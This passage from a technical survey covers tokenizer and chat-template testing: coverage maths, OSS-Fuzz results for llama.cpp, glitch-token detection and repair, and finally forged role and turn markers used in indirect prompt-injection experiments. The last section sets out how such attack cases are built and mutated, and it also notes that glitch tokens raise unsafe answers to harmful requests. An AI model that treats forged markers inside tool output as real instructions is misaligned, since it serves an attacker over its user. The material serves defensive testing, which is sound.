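A more compact method packs the pairs into long strings without repeating any. The symbols can be drawn as points, with an arrow from each point to every point, including itself, so that each arrow stands for one ordered pair. Because every point has 265 arrows coming in and 265 going out, there is a route that follows each arrow exactly once and returns to its start. The symbols along that route form a de Bruijn sequence. The tester can cut it into strings of 500 symbols, starting each string with the last symbol of the one before so that no pair is lost at the cut. A similar sequence exists for triples.

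| | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations of 265 symbols | 70,225 | 18,609,625 |
| Positions in 100 random strings of 500 | 49,900 | 49,800 |
| Share those strings should cover | 51% | 0.27% |
| Random strings needed for 95% | about 422 | about 112,000 |
| Strings needed for 100% without repeats | 141 | 37,369 |

Adding 41 strings to the default run would therefore raise the coverage of pairs from about half to all. Even the 37,369 strings for triples are practical. They contain 18.7 million symbols, perhaps half a gigabyte of text. In splintr's benchmark, Hugging Face's tokenizer processes ordinary text in batches at about 15 megabytes a second. At that speed the job would take well under a minute, though text made of special tokens may be slower.

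When a string packs several pairs together, one bad pair can hide a later one, because llama.cpp's script logs only the first mismatch in each string. Two-symbol strings avoid this, and they need no shrinking when they fail.

Some failures may depend on two tokens that don't touch, such as a marker that opens a header and a wrong marker that closes it a few tokens later. For these, testers can use a covering array, which is a set of equally long strings in which any two positions, adjacent or not, take on every possible pair of symbols. For strings of six symbols from the same pool, a short recipe is enough. Number the symbols from 0 to 264. For every choice of two numbers a and b, write the string

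b, a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

and replace each number by its remainder after division by 265. The symbols in any two positions determine a and b, so every pair of symbols occurs in those two positions exactly once. (This works because 265 is 5 times 53, and none of the numbers from 1 to 4 shares a factor with it.) The result is 70,225 strings, compared with about 346 trillion for trying every string of six. The same number of random strings would cover only about 63% of the pairs in any two positions.

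Systematic strings still contain only the symbols the tester listed. If a bug requires three line breaks and the list has one, neither systematic nor random testing is likely to find it unless a string happens to repeat the line break often enough. It makes sense to enumerate the pairs first, then use the remaining time for random strings with more varied material between the markers.

### Changes of role

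For chat templates, the share of role transitions a campaign has tried, such as a user's turn followed by an assistant's, is a better measure of coverage than pairs of tokens. Token pairs can be a poor guide to what a template does with a conversation.

A template with four roles might allow a system message only at the start, require user and assistant turns to alternate, and place a tool's result between two assistant turns. Of the 16 ordered pairs of roles, this template allows five and forbids 11. The allowed transitions are system to user, user to assistant, assistant to user, assistant to tool, and tool to assistant. A tester should count allowed and forbidden transitions separately because they need different oracles. The tokenizer should produce the same IDs as the reference for an allowed transition, but for a forbidden one the tester has to decide whether the template should raise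 an error, repair the conversation or pass it on unchanged. Forged markers often produce forbidden transitions, since a system header typed inside a user's message makes a system turn follow a user turn.

For Llama 3, the 500-item generator covers none of the 16. Its pool contains the markers that open and close a header but none of the role names that belong between them, so it should cover half of all symbol pairs without ever producing a valid header. DeepSeek V3 has one special token for the user and another for the assistant, according to splintr, so joining symbols at random does produce role changes, although many of the messages are empty. A fuzzer for Llama 3 could also produce role changes by treating each complete header as one symbol.

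### What zero failures rules out

Coverage describes the inputs. A separate calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run.

Suppose each string from a generator has the same probability p of exposing a bug, independently of the others. A run of n strings then finds no bugs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, which statisticians call the rule of three, means that if more than 3/n of the generator's strings exposed a bug, at least 95% of such runs would find one.

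For the embedding model BGE-M3, splintr's 25,000 clean checks come from only 6,250 strings, each apparently tested in four modes. The four checks of a string aren't independent, since a tokenizer that mishandles a marker in one mode will often mishandle it in the others. The bound should therefore use the number of strings, which gives 3/6,250, or about 0.05%. Using all 25,000 checks would give 0.012%, which is too low. The documented command for Mistral uses 2,014 strings. If each of the two Mistral vocabularies got that many, the bound for each is about 0.15%.

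Repeating a run with the same random seed doesn't tighten the bound, so neither does rerunning splintr's automatic test, which reuses the same strings.

The rule also requires a random sample. splintr's loader for llama.cpp's file format passes all 46 stored cases for each of 13 vocabularies. These cases are a fixed list, so passing them doesn't bound the failure rate for other strings.

The bound on the failure rate applies only to strings from the same generator. Zhang and Cao's software passed sixty million generated checks, which would put its failure rate below one in 20 million, but web text then exposed an error that the generator could not have triggered. For BGE-M3, the 0.05% bound likewise covers only special and added tokens joined at random, not chat transcripts, web pages, or markers with white space around them.

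How reassuring a clean run is also depends on the kind of bug. In the default run of llama.cpp's generator, each of the 265 symbols should occur about 189 times. If the tokenizer always mishandled one of the special tokens, the run would almost certainly reveal it. If only one ordered pair of symbols caused the failure, the run would miss it about half the time. With five such pairs, it would miss all of them about 3% of the time. If the failure required one particular triple, the run would miss it more than 99% of the time.

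### llama.cpp in Google's OSS-Fuzz

Unlike the generators above, coverage-guided fuzzers use feedback. Google runs them continuously for open-source projects through a service called OSS-Fuzz. The service reports crashes, memory leaks and undefined behavior, according to the documentation of Apache Axis2/C, a project that uses it. Many of its tests use libFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, along with sanitizers, which check a program for memory errors and similar faults while it runs.

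llama.cpp is among the projects in OSS-Fuzz. A coverage report of 12 April 2026, *Fuzz introspector* (2026), lists six fuzz targets, which are small programs that pass the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the software. None of the six bears the tokenizer's name.

| Fuzz target | Functions within reach | Functions that ran | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| fuzz_grammar | 285 | 19 | 14.39% |
| fuzz_apply_template | 17 | 7 | 70.59% |
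| fuzz_load_model | 1,103 | 56 | 5.53% |
| fuzz_structured | 1,103 | 56 | 5.53% |
| fuzz_json_to_grammar | 675 | 511 | 76.3% |
| fuzz_inference | 1,521 | 232 | 22.75% |

The percentages don't match the counts because the tool calculates them from the functions that did not run. For the chat-template target, its analysis of the source code finds 17 reachable functions. The tool subtracts the five known not to have run and reports 12 out of 17, although only seven functions appear in the record of what ran. According to the report, the analysis of reachable code is approximate and the numbers need not add up.

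Four of the targets run some code in llama-vocab.cpp, the file that contains the tokenizer, but this is weak evidence that they test tokenization. The grammar target, for example, runs 15 of the 38 lines of a function, in that file or nearby, that looks up a token named in a grammar. In each of the two targets that load models, about 7,450 of some 7,700 function calls in the code can be reached only through a single point that the fuzzer hasn't passed, probably because a mutated model file fails an early check.

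A target meant for the tokenizer would load a valid vocabulary once and have the fuzzer mutate only the text. It would also benefit from a dictionary, a file of strings that libFuzzer can insert into its inputs, listing the model's special tokens. Without one, the fuzzer has to assemble each marker by mutation, and if the tokenizer finds markers by table lookup, a nearly correct marker may produce little new coverage to guide the search. *Specialized Harnesses*, the documentation of an independent set of fuzzing programs, lists one that covers tokenization as part of parsing server requests.

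*Specialized Harnesses* also mentions about 50 variants in llama.cpp's built-in chat-template code. This makes the template target's 70.59% function coverage hard to interpret, because its main function contains the logic for many templates and counts as covered after the fuzzer reaches just one. An earlier report, *Fuzz introspector* (2025), gives the same figures for this target in December 2025. Function coverage had evidently stopped rising, but that doesn't show whether the fuzzer kept trying new templates or new orders of roles.

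A wrong token ID rarely causes a crash, so even with a good tokenizer target, OSS-Fuzz would usually miss it unless the target's programmer added a comparison with a second tokenizer.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, so in 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as an alternative in DeepXplore, a system for testing such networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. TensorFuzz, which Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow presented in 2018, kept an input if it produced activations far enough from those of earlier inputs. Other researchers divided each neuron's normal output range into sections and counted the sections that tests reached, or counted the neurons whose output went outside that range.

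Critics soon reported that some of these measures correlated poorly with model quality. Most of that work concerned image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven criteria on language models, the largest a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama.

In their main experiment, they tested whether inputs that cause errors add more coverage than inputs that are merely new. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspelling a word. Some of the altered texts led the model to a wrong answer, while others did not change its answer. On average, the texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more neuron coverage than the others, when they should have added much more if coverage were a good guide to faults. For decoder-only models, the type used in most chatbots, the share of neurons pushed outside their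 normal range rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless changes and by 22.1 with changes that caused errors.

The simplest measure also saturates when the threshold is low. The original texts alone activated every neuron in BERT, an older Google model, so no further test could raise the score. With a high threshold, the original texts activated 37% of Llama 2's neurons, and adding one set of misclassified texts raised this to 42%.

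Coverage worked better as a measure of how varied a set of tests was. On classification tasks, the criteria ranked test sets by diversity as expected in 26 of 33 configurations. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the creation of new tests, they found only slightly more inputs that caused errors. The increase is given as 4.56% in their abstract and 3.35% in their introduction.

These experiments used news articles, film reviews and similar texts, so they are only indirect evidence about special tokens. Another reason for doubt is that Ren and colleagues computed coverage by averaging each neuron's output over all the tokens in an input. If one marker among 100 tokens produces an extreme output at its own position, that output gets only a hundredth of the weight in the average. A fuzzer for special tokens would do better to record activations at the marker itself.

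*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports more encouraging results for coverage. It found significant differences in neuron coverage between ordinary queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do things its developer trained it to refuse. The paper proposes using these differences to detect jailbreaks, to choose which tests to run first and to generate new attacks. These results are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues, because coverage could help detect jailbreaks and still be a poor way to search for failures. Jailbreaks are often strange texts, and strange text may raise coverage whether or not the model complies.

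Prompt fuzzers can work without measuring neuron activity. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) ranks starting prompts and ways of rewriting them by how often an oracle classifies the model's response as a successful injection.

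## Sweeping the vocabulary for tokens a model cannot handle

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published a blog post about strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, behave strangely. The best known was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. Vocabulary entries that cause such behavior became known as glitch tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues give a later example from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model answered sensibly when they asked about the game studio Nitrome, but when they deleted one space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome" and the model talked about curry.

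Newer models still have the problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Even large vocabularies have only about 260,000 tokens, so a tester can try each one. But researchers disagree about what counts as a failure. Published counts of bad tokens range from 20 to 6,425 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and its chat version, which share a 32,000-token vocabulary.

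### Why some entries are barely trained

Developers usually fit the tokenizer on one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first can get its own token but rarely appear in the second.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens in 24 open models. They confirmed 67 in the largest GPT-2 model they tested, many of them fragments of usernames. They confirmed 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different data. These include "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed in GPT-2, so the same entry can be a glitch token in one model and not in another. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model, had only ten confirmed tokens.

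A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long, useless tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, to one file. The file's author had repeated dummy text to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

Byte-pair encoding also keeps shorter tokens in the vocabulary after merging them into longer ones. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitrome" and "TheNitromeFan", which was built from it. If the shorter string nearly always occurs inside the longer one, the tokenizer usually merges it further, so the model rarely receives the shorter token.

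Developers leave other entries unused on purpose, such as slots reserved for future markers. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba, a model from AI21. Some entries are unreachable, meaning no text produces them. Cohere's Command R models contain more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all clearly untrained.

Land and Bartolo expected mask tokens to be completely untrained, but in many models they had apparently appeared in the training data. This is probably because programmers write these markers in code and tutorials, and the tokenizer matched them as special tokens. If so, token injection occurred in the training data without an attacker.

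### Testing every entry

The simplest search asks the model about each vocabulary entry in turn. Li and colleagues did this for seven models that use three tokenizers with 182,517 entries between them. They set three tasks:

- repeat the string;
- spell it with hyphens between the characters;
- give its length.

Each prompt shows worked examples and then the beginning of the answer, which the model only has to complete. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks on it. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always output the most probable next token, and ran each experiment five times. They collected 7,895 glitch tokens.

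In a separate timing test on eight open models, a full sweep took about six hours and used about two million tokens per model on average. The sweep doesn't need access to the weights, so it also works through an API.

The results of a sweep apply only to the model tested, so developers can't reuse a list of glitch tokens from a related model without checking it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, but only 65% of their glitch tokens overlap. For the two Llama 2 chat models in the study, the overlap is 34%.

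### Finding candidates in the embeddings

Land and Bartolo's method tests only about 2% of the vocabulary. It uses the traces that training leaves in the model's embeddings.

A model has an input embedding for each token, which represents the token when the model reads it, and an output embedding, which helps determine how probable the token is as the next one. Without weight decay, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the input, so the embedding of a token that never appears stays at its small initial value. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step and so moves that embedding towards zero. Sorting tokens by the length of their input embedding vectors, shortest first, puts the least trained ones at the top.

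Some models use one table for both purposes, and there the method looks at direction instead of length. At each training step, the output embeddings of all tokens that never appear get a similar push, so they end up pointing the same way. The tester chooses a set R of tokens that are known to be unused and averages their output embeddings E:

u = (1/|R|) Σ E_i, summed over the tokens i in R

The distance of any token i from this average is

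d_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

A value near zero means that the token points in the same direction as the unused ones.

The set R often consists of reserved special tokens. The method then assumes that these tokens are untrained and uses them to find other untrained tokens. This is risky if the reserved tokens appeared in the training data, as many mask tokens did.

Three prompts then test each candidate. The first shows about 20 identical trials of a device that repeats its input exactly. The second asks an assistant to explain what a phrase means, after an example in which the assistant repeats the phrase before explaining it. The third repeats the token several times in a row. A token is confirmed as one the model cannot handle if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

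To check the shortcut, Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of the failures were among the 993 candidates. The shortcut found 92% of the failures with 2% of the prompts, although only 18% of the candidates failed. The embedding measures also correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, based on counts provided by OLMo's developers.

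The 92% may not hold for models with more bad tokens. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of 2,966 candidates failed, so there are probably many more failures just below the cutoff. The length measure also depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so only the measures based on output embeddings worked.

For closed models, a tester can take candidate tokens from an open model with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo asked commercial chat models to reformat a list of such strings in a Python program without changing any element. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. Mistral's "large" model sometimes answered with special tokens, including a tool-call marker and a numbered control token, which later appeared in the published vocabulary of another Mistral model. In GPT-4o, one rare character seemed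 to make the model produce an end-of-text token. A sweep of ordinary tokens can therefore also reveal special tokens that the provider has not documented.

### Clusters, activations and gradients

Other researchers have tried to reduce the cost of a sweep by predicting which tokens will fail. Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens lie close together in the embedding space. Their program GlitchHunter uses this in a loop:

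1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours.
2. It divides the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly connected groups.
3. It tests a 5% sample of each cluster with prompts and keeps the clusters in which it finds glitch tokens.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining tokens until the set stops shrinking.

On the eight open models, GlitchHunter needed 0.54 million tokens on average, 73% fewer than a full sweep. The paper gives an average time of 73 minutes, but the times for the individual models average about 83. GlitchHunter found 63.2% of all failing tokens (its recall), and 99.4% of the tokens it reported really do fail (its precision).

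The precision is surprisingly high for a method that accepts whole clusters after testing a small sample, because such a method would probably accept some normal tokens too. A final test of every accepted token would explain the figure, but the published algorithm doesn't include one.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the model's internal activity while it processes the token. In Llama 2, glitch tokens produced unusual patterns of attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier tokens, and unusually scattered values in the layers that process each position. The differences were largest in the later layers, roughly 19 to 31.

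GlitchProber labels a small sample of tokens with a repetition test. It records the model's internal values for each token, compresses them to a few dimensions, and trains a classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones in the rest of the vocabulary. On five models it reached an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.86 and took about 40% less time than earlier methods. GlitchHunter's averages correspond to an F1 of 0.77, but it used different models and a different test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Because GlitchProber's classifier is trained on the repetition labels, it also learns any mistakes in them.

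GlitchMiner, which Wu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, searches for tokens that make the model uncertain about what comes next. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The gradient shows how the entropy would change if the input token's embedding moved slightly. A program can use it to estimate which nearby vocabulary entries would raise the entropy most, and then test only those. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights. Ranking by entropy alone would also place a token low if the model confidently mistook it for another word.

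### What happened to the special tokens

None of these papers gives a separate failure rate for special tokens, although three of the searches cover whole vocabularies. Li and colleagues have a class called "special token", but it covers tokens with characters outside the basic English set, such as the "é" in "réalis". Tang and colleagues tested all 128,256 entries in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so their total must include the 256 special-token slots, but they don't list those results separately.

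Land and Bartolo recognise special tokens by their angle or square brackets and list them separately from other unreachable tokens. They exclude a token from the search if decoding its ID to text and encoding that text again doesn't return the same ID. Whether an unused special token adds to a model's count therefore depends partly on whether the tokenizer recognises the marker when it is typed as text.

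That round-trip test can find special-token bugs on its own. It showed that the tokenizers of Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi were splitting special tokens for HTML tags into pieces, and Google released a fix for Gemma.

The study of StarCoder2 found a more serious fault. The model's vocabulary lacks one rare byte value, and the tokenizer substitutes the end-of-text token when that byte appears in the input. A user could therefore insert a real special token without typing its name, and a filter that looks for the name would miss it.

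Repetition is a poor test for many special tokens. Jamba's start-of-text marker is its only special token that was trained, yet the model gave it a probability of about one in 100 million in the repetition prompts. We would expect this, because the marker always appears at the beginning of the input and the model never has to write it. A repetition test would report it as a glitch token even though the model processes it correctly. Checking the length of the input embedding avoids this error, because training does change that vector.

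A tester could check reserved slots by inserting each ID into an ordinary question and seeing whether the answer changes. Testing 256 slots takes little work, but it requires a server or a local copy of the model that accepts token IDs.

### Well-trained tokens that fail in pairs

Testing tokens one at a time can't find failures that require a pair of tokens. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports many such pairs among tokens that contain only part of a character.

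UTF-8 stores most Chinese and Japanese characters as three bytes. Byte-pair encoding ignores the boundaries between characters, so one token may end with the first two bytes of a character and the next may begin with the third, and neither token is valid text on its own. Land and Bartolo left such tokens out of their prompted tests because they couldn't write them as text.

Jang and colleagues joined incomplete tokens into pairs that form valid text but mix two scripts, such as Japanese and Chinese. They assumed that such pairs rarely appear in training. They ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's embedding measure and used only the better-trained half. They also checked that the tokenizer produces the intended pair from the text, so an ordinary user could type it.

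The researchers then asked each model about the phrase in three ways and counted a failure only if the model never repeated the phrase correctly. For comparison, they built pairs from complete tokens with nearly the same training rank. They tested 100 pairs per model, or 71 for Mistral-Nemo.

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Possible pairs | Improbable pairs that failed | Pairs of complete tokens that failed | Improbable pairs that failed when split differently |
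|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1,224 | 71,000 | 43% | 0% | 3% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 1,222 | 36,000 | 79% | 26% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1,320 | 39,000 | 38% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1,307 | 135,000 | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Command R | 2,956 | 1,479,000 | 56% | 9% | 57% |

The last column is a control, since a model might fail on these phrases only because they are strange. Jang and colleagues encoded the same phrases again, cutting the text at character boundaries so that every token contained whole characters. If strangeness were the cause, the model should have done worse with this encoding, because the token sequences are longer and the tokenizer never produces them.

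For Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, the failures almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that the incomplete tokens caused them. The control is less convincing for Exaone, which still failed on about half of the phrases, and for Command R, which did no better than before. The researchers suggest that Command R's much larger vocabulary may have affected how its tokens were trained, but they didn't test this.

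The percentages apply to pairs that the researchers chose because they looked unlikely, so they are weak evidence about the other 71,000 possible pairs in Llama 3.1. Jang and colleagues didn't test special tokens, but their experiment shows that a model can handle two tokens well on average and still fail on the pair. This matters for special tokens because two of them can each be common in training but never appear next to each other.

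### Other splits of the same text

The control sequences in that experiment are non-canonical, meaning they decode to the right text but differ from what the tokenizer would produce. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Zheng and colleagues reported that language models can often handle such sequences. Tang and colleagues cite this paper and several others as evidence that some models tolerate unusual splits or even benefit from them.

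Models also produce such sequences themselves. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) had three models generate texts, converted the tokens to text, and encoded the text again. A model might generate "no" and "body" as two tokens, for example, while its tokenizer encodes "nobody" as one. The new token IDs differed from the original ones in 18% of Llama 2's 100-token texts, 53% of its 400-token texts, and 66% of Qwen2.5's 400-token texts.

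Such differences affected at most about one token in 200 in most of the tests, but they accumulate over a long text. In Llama 2, some came from start and end markers that the model generated in the middle of its output. A chat program that stores the conversation as text and re-encodes it every turn will sometimes give the model different token IDs from the ones it generated.

Because of this tolerance, a strange sequence of IDs is not enough to make a model fail. The improbable pairs are the tokenizer's normal output, and in Llama 3.1 they cause far more failures than the artificial sequences do. A tester who finds a failing string should therefore retry it with a different encoding. If the failure disappears, the particular tokens probably caused it, not the text.

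### Does it matter if a model can't repeat a string?

Every method above uses repetition or a similar task, and the number of tokens flagged varies greatly with the details of the test. The table compares results for two model families with 32,000-entry vocabularies. The figures for Li and colleagues are calculated from their published recall.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1% in three repetitive prompts, top 2% of candidates only | 20 | 53 |
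| Li and colleagues: fails repetition, spelling or length, with worked examples in the prompt | about 2,300 | about 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues: fails a simple request to repeat the token | 6,425 | – |
| Tang and colleagues: fails repetition | – | 3,058 |
| Tang and colleagues: fails repetition, spelling or length | – | 6,240 |

The model versions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain such gaps. Zhang and colleagues used one task and Li and colleagues used three, so Li's team should have found more failures in Llama 2, but it found about a third as many. Li's prompts included worked examples and the start of the answer, which probably made the request clearer. Many of the 6,425 failures may therefore reflect the wording of the request more than defects in the tokens.

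Some tokens on the longer lists are ordinary words. Li and colleagues count the German "wurden" as a glitch token because a Llama 2 model repeated it as "werden", another form of the same verb. They also report that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the tokens in three widely used datasets of instructions and chats. Tokens this common can't be strings the model never saw, so their definition must cover simple copying mistakes as well as under-trained tokens.

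The length task is the most questionable. On average, 22% of the tokens that Tang and colleagues classify as glitch tokens fail only because the model miscounts their characters. They argue that these failures come from particular tokens, not just a general weakness in counting, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the task. But the characters in a long or unusual token are harder to count even if the model has seen the token often.

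Land and Bartolo deliberately chose a strict threshold. They warn that some tokens pass their test but still cause errors in other prompts, while others fail for harmless reasons, such as a model's tendency to translate foreign words into English.

To find out whether glitch tokens matter in practice, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and gave the models three more realistic tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying a sentence, and completing a program that uses the string as a name. The models failed at least one task for 71% of the tokens, which shows that the failures aren't confined to artificial repetition prompts. The evidence would be stronger with the same test on normal tokens, because a model can miscopy any text.

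All three tasks depend on the exact string. On general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the effect was tiny. The ten models answered 489 questions that contained a glitch token the researchers could replace with other tokens for the same text. Replacing it improved the outcome of five questions and worsened that of two.

The evidence on safety is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe a string of punctuation that made text-davinci-003 insult the user. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and another language model judged 23.4% of the answers unsafe. They give no figure for the same requests without the glitch tokens, so some of the answers may have been unsafe anyway. When they replaced the glitch tokens, the share fell to 6.1%. The text of the requests was the same both times, so the tokens evidently affected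 the answers.

A model's failure to repeat a token matters to a company that needs exact copies of product codes or variable names. For most other uses, a long list of glitch tokens overstates the danger, so a tester should also report what happens in realistic tasks.

### Repairs

The easiest solution is to prevent the problem before training. Land and Bartolo advise developers to process text the same way for the tokenizer, model training and inference, and to decide explicitly how to treat special tokens that appear as plain text. They also recommend encoding and decoding the whole vocabulary to find unreachable entries, and looking for under-trained tokens after a small training run.

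Several teams have tried to change how an already trained model processes glitch tokens. GlitchProber pushes unusual internal values back towards the range that normal tokens produce, which repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average in its developers' own tests. GlitchEdit mixes the token's embedding with those of normal neighbours, and GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component that switches on for the affected tokens. All three need access to the model's internals.

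Tang and colleagues wanted to repair glitch tokens without changing the model. They first tried deleting the merge rules that create these tokens, so that the tokenizer would split the strings into smaller pieces. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B, but it broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. In Qwen's vocabulary, for example, "Infrastructure" is a normal token built from the glitch token "rastructure". When the merge rule for "rastructure" is deleted, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on it. Models can handle strings that are split differently from usual, but not reliably enough for a repair that changes splits across a whole vocabulary.

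Their program GlitchPatch therefore keeps the tokenizer and replaces glitch tokens one at a time, after the tokenizer has finished. Before deployment, it looks for the best replacement for each glitch token:

1. It lists the ways to write the same bytes with normal tokens, adding at most eight tokens.
2. It ranks them with a quick estimate, based on how often each piece and each pair of neighbouring pieces fails, and keeps the best eight.
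3. It discards any that fail one of three tests for repetition, spelling and length.
4. It scores the rest with 12 further prompts and takes the best.
5. It accepts the winner only if it passes four more prompts that played no part in the choice.

The score in the fourth step is

U = N_fix/m − 2 N_reg/m₊ − 0.02 Δ/8

Here m is the number of prompts (12), m₊ is the number the original token passes, N_fix is the number of failures the replacement corrects, N_reg is the number of passes it turns into failures, and Δ is the number of added tokens. The score must exceed 0.05. Suppose the original passes six prompts, and a replacement with two extra tokens corrects five failures but causes one new failure. Its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08, which is just enough. If it caused two new failures, the score would be negative.

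When the model is in use, the program looks up each token ID in a table and substitutes the replacement if there is one. The next table gives the results of all four repairs in Tang and colleagues' tests. Without any repair, accuracy on the three realistic tasks was 45.2%, and 23.4% of answers were unsafe.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed, ten models | Accuracy on realistic tasks, five models | Unsafe answers, three models | Added response time |
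|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 46.8% | 21.2% | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 51.9% | 8.8% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 57.9% | 15.6% | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 67.8% | 6.1% | under 0.1% |

GlitchProber did half as well here as in its developers' tests, which used other models. Tang and colleagues configured the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

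The fix rate for GlitchPatch is also somewhat inflated, because the program selects replacements by their success at repetition, spelling and length, and the final test measures the same three skills with different wording. The realistic tasks are a fairer test. GlitchPatch still leads on them by ten percentage points, although about a third of the answers remain wrong.

GlitchCleaner fixes more tokens than GlitchEdit but leaves nearly twice as many unsafe answers. This is further evidence that repetition and spelling scores don't measure safety.

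Tang and colleagues report that GlitchPatch damages no normal tokens. This follows from its design, since it never replaces a normal token's ID. A replacement could still disturb the words around it, so they also asked three models questions about the neighbouring text. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

In Qwen3.8, 5% of the glitch tokens have no replacement because they are so short that no combination of normal tokens gives the same bytes. Developers must also rebuild the table whenever they change the model. Rebuilding it took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

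GlitchPatch does not repair special tokens. It keeps their IDs and order, and never uses them as pieces of a replacement. This is sensible because splitting a role marker would destroy it. For an unused reserved slot, the simpler protection is to reject its ID in user input before it reaches the model.

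## Experiments with forged role and turn markers

Role markers are dangerous because a chat model has learned them well, whereas glitch tokens cause trouble because a model has learned too little about them. A chat model's own markers appear at the start of nearly every turn in its training conversations, so if they appear inside a web page, the model may treat the words after them as a message from a new speaker.

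The usual experiment involves an agent, which is a language model that can call tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a letter from a landlord, and an attacker has added a line telling the agent to send a link to a colleague. The agent should ignore the line because the letter arrives as tool output, which has no authority to give orders. The researcher puts forged markers around the line, so that the tool's turn seems to end and a user's turn seems to begin, and measures how much more often the agent obeys. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model directly.

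*ChatBug* (2024) described the underlying weakness early on: a chat template sets a rigid format that the model has to follow but the user doesn't. Some later projects, such as *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), vary the template to get past a model's safety training. Injection experiments test only whether the model treats a marker inside data as a real change of speaker.

### Building cases from a template

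A generator starts with the target's own template and an instruction that the model should ignore. It wraps the instruction in a marker that closes the current turn and a header that opens a new one. It can then vary the result in several ways:

- drop a marker, repeat it, or change the order;
- insert an extra marker between two pieces of genuine text;
- swap one role for another;
- use the markers of another model family;
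- misspell a marker slightly;
- place the text in a user's message or in a tool result.

The number of cases grows quickly. Dropping and reordering four different markers gives 65 versions, counting the one with no markers at all.

The version without markers is an important control because some models obey injected instructions even without forged markers. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) found that Llama 4 followed half of the plain-text injections in one benchmark. A tester who had tried only forged markers would have attributed all of those failures to the markers.

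*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) studies applications that build prompts with Handlebars, a template language from web development. Handlebars can escape inserted text, replacing characters that have a special meaning in web pages with harmless codes. The study writes each scenario in the markers of every family it covers, then calculates what share of the marker types survive escaping unchanged. This calculation doesn't require a model and involves no randomness, so it needs only one run. The escaping rewrites angle brackets but not square ones, so it breaks the markers of some families and leaves others intact.

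### A packaged test

Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, includes a plugin for testing with forged markers. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* uses "plugin" to mean a generator of hostile inputs. According to Promptfoo's *Special Token Injection for LLMs*, this plugin writes messages meant to break out of the user's turn and add a system or assistant turn. In the documented example, the forged system turn tells the model to reply with a fixed code string, and the oracle checks the reply for that string.

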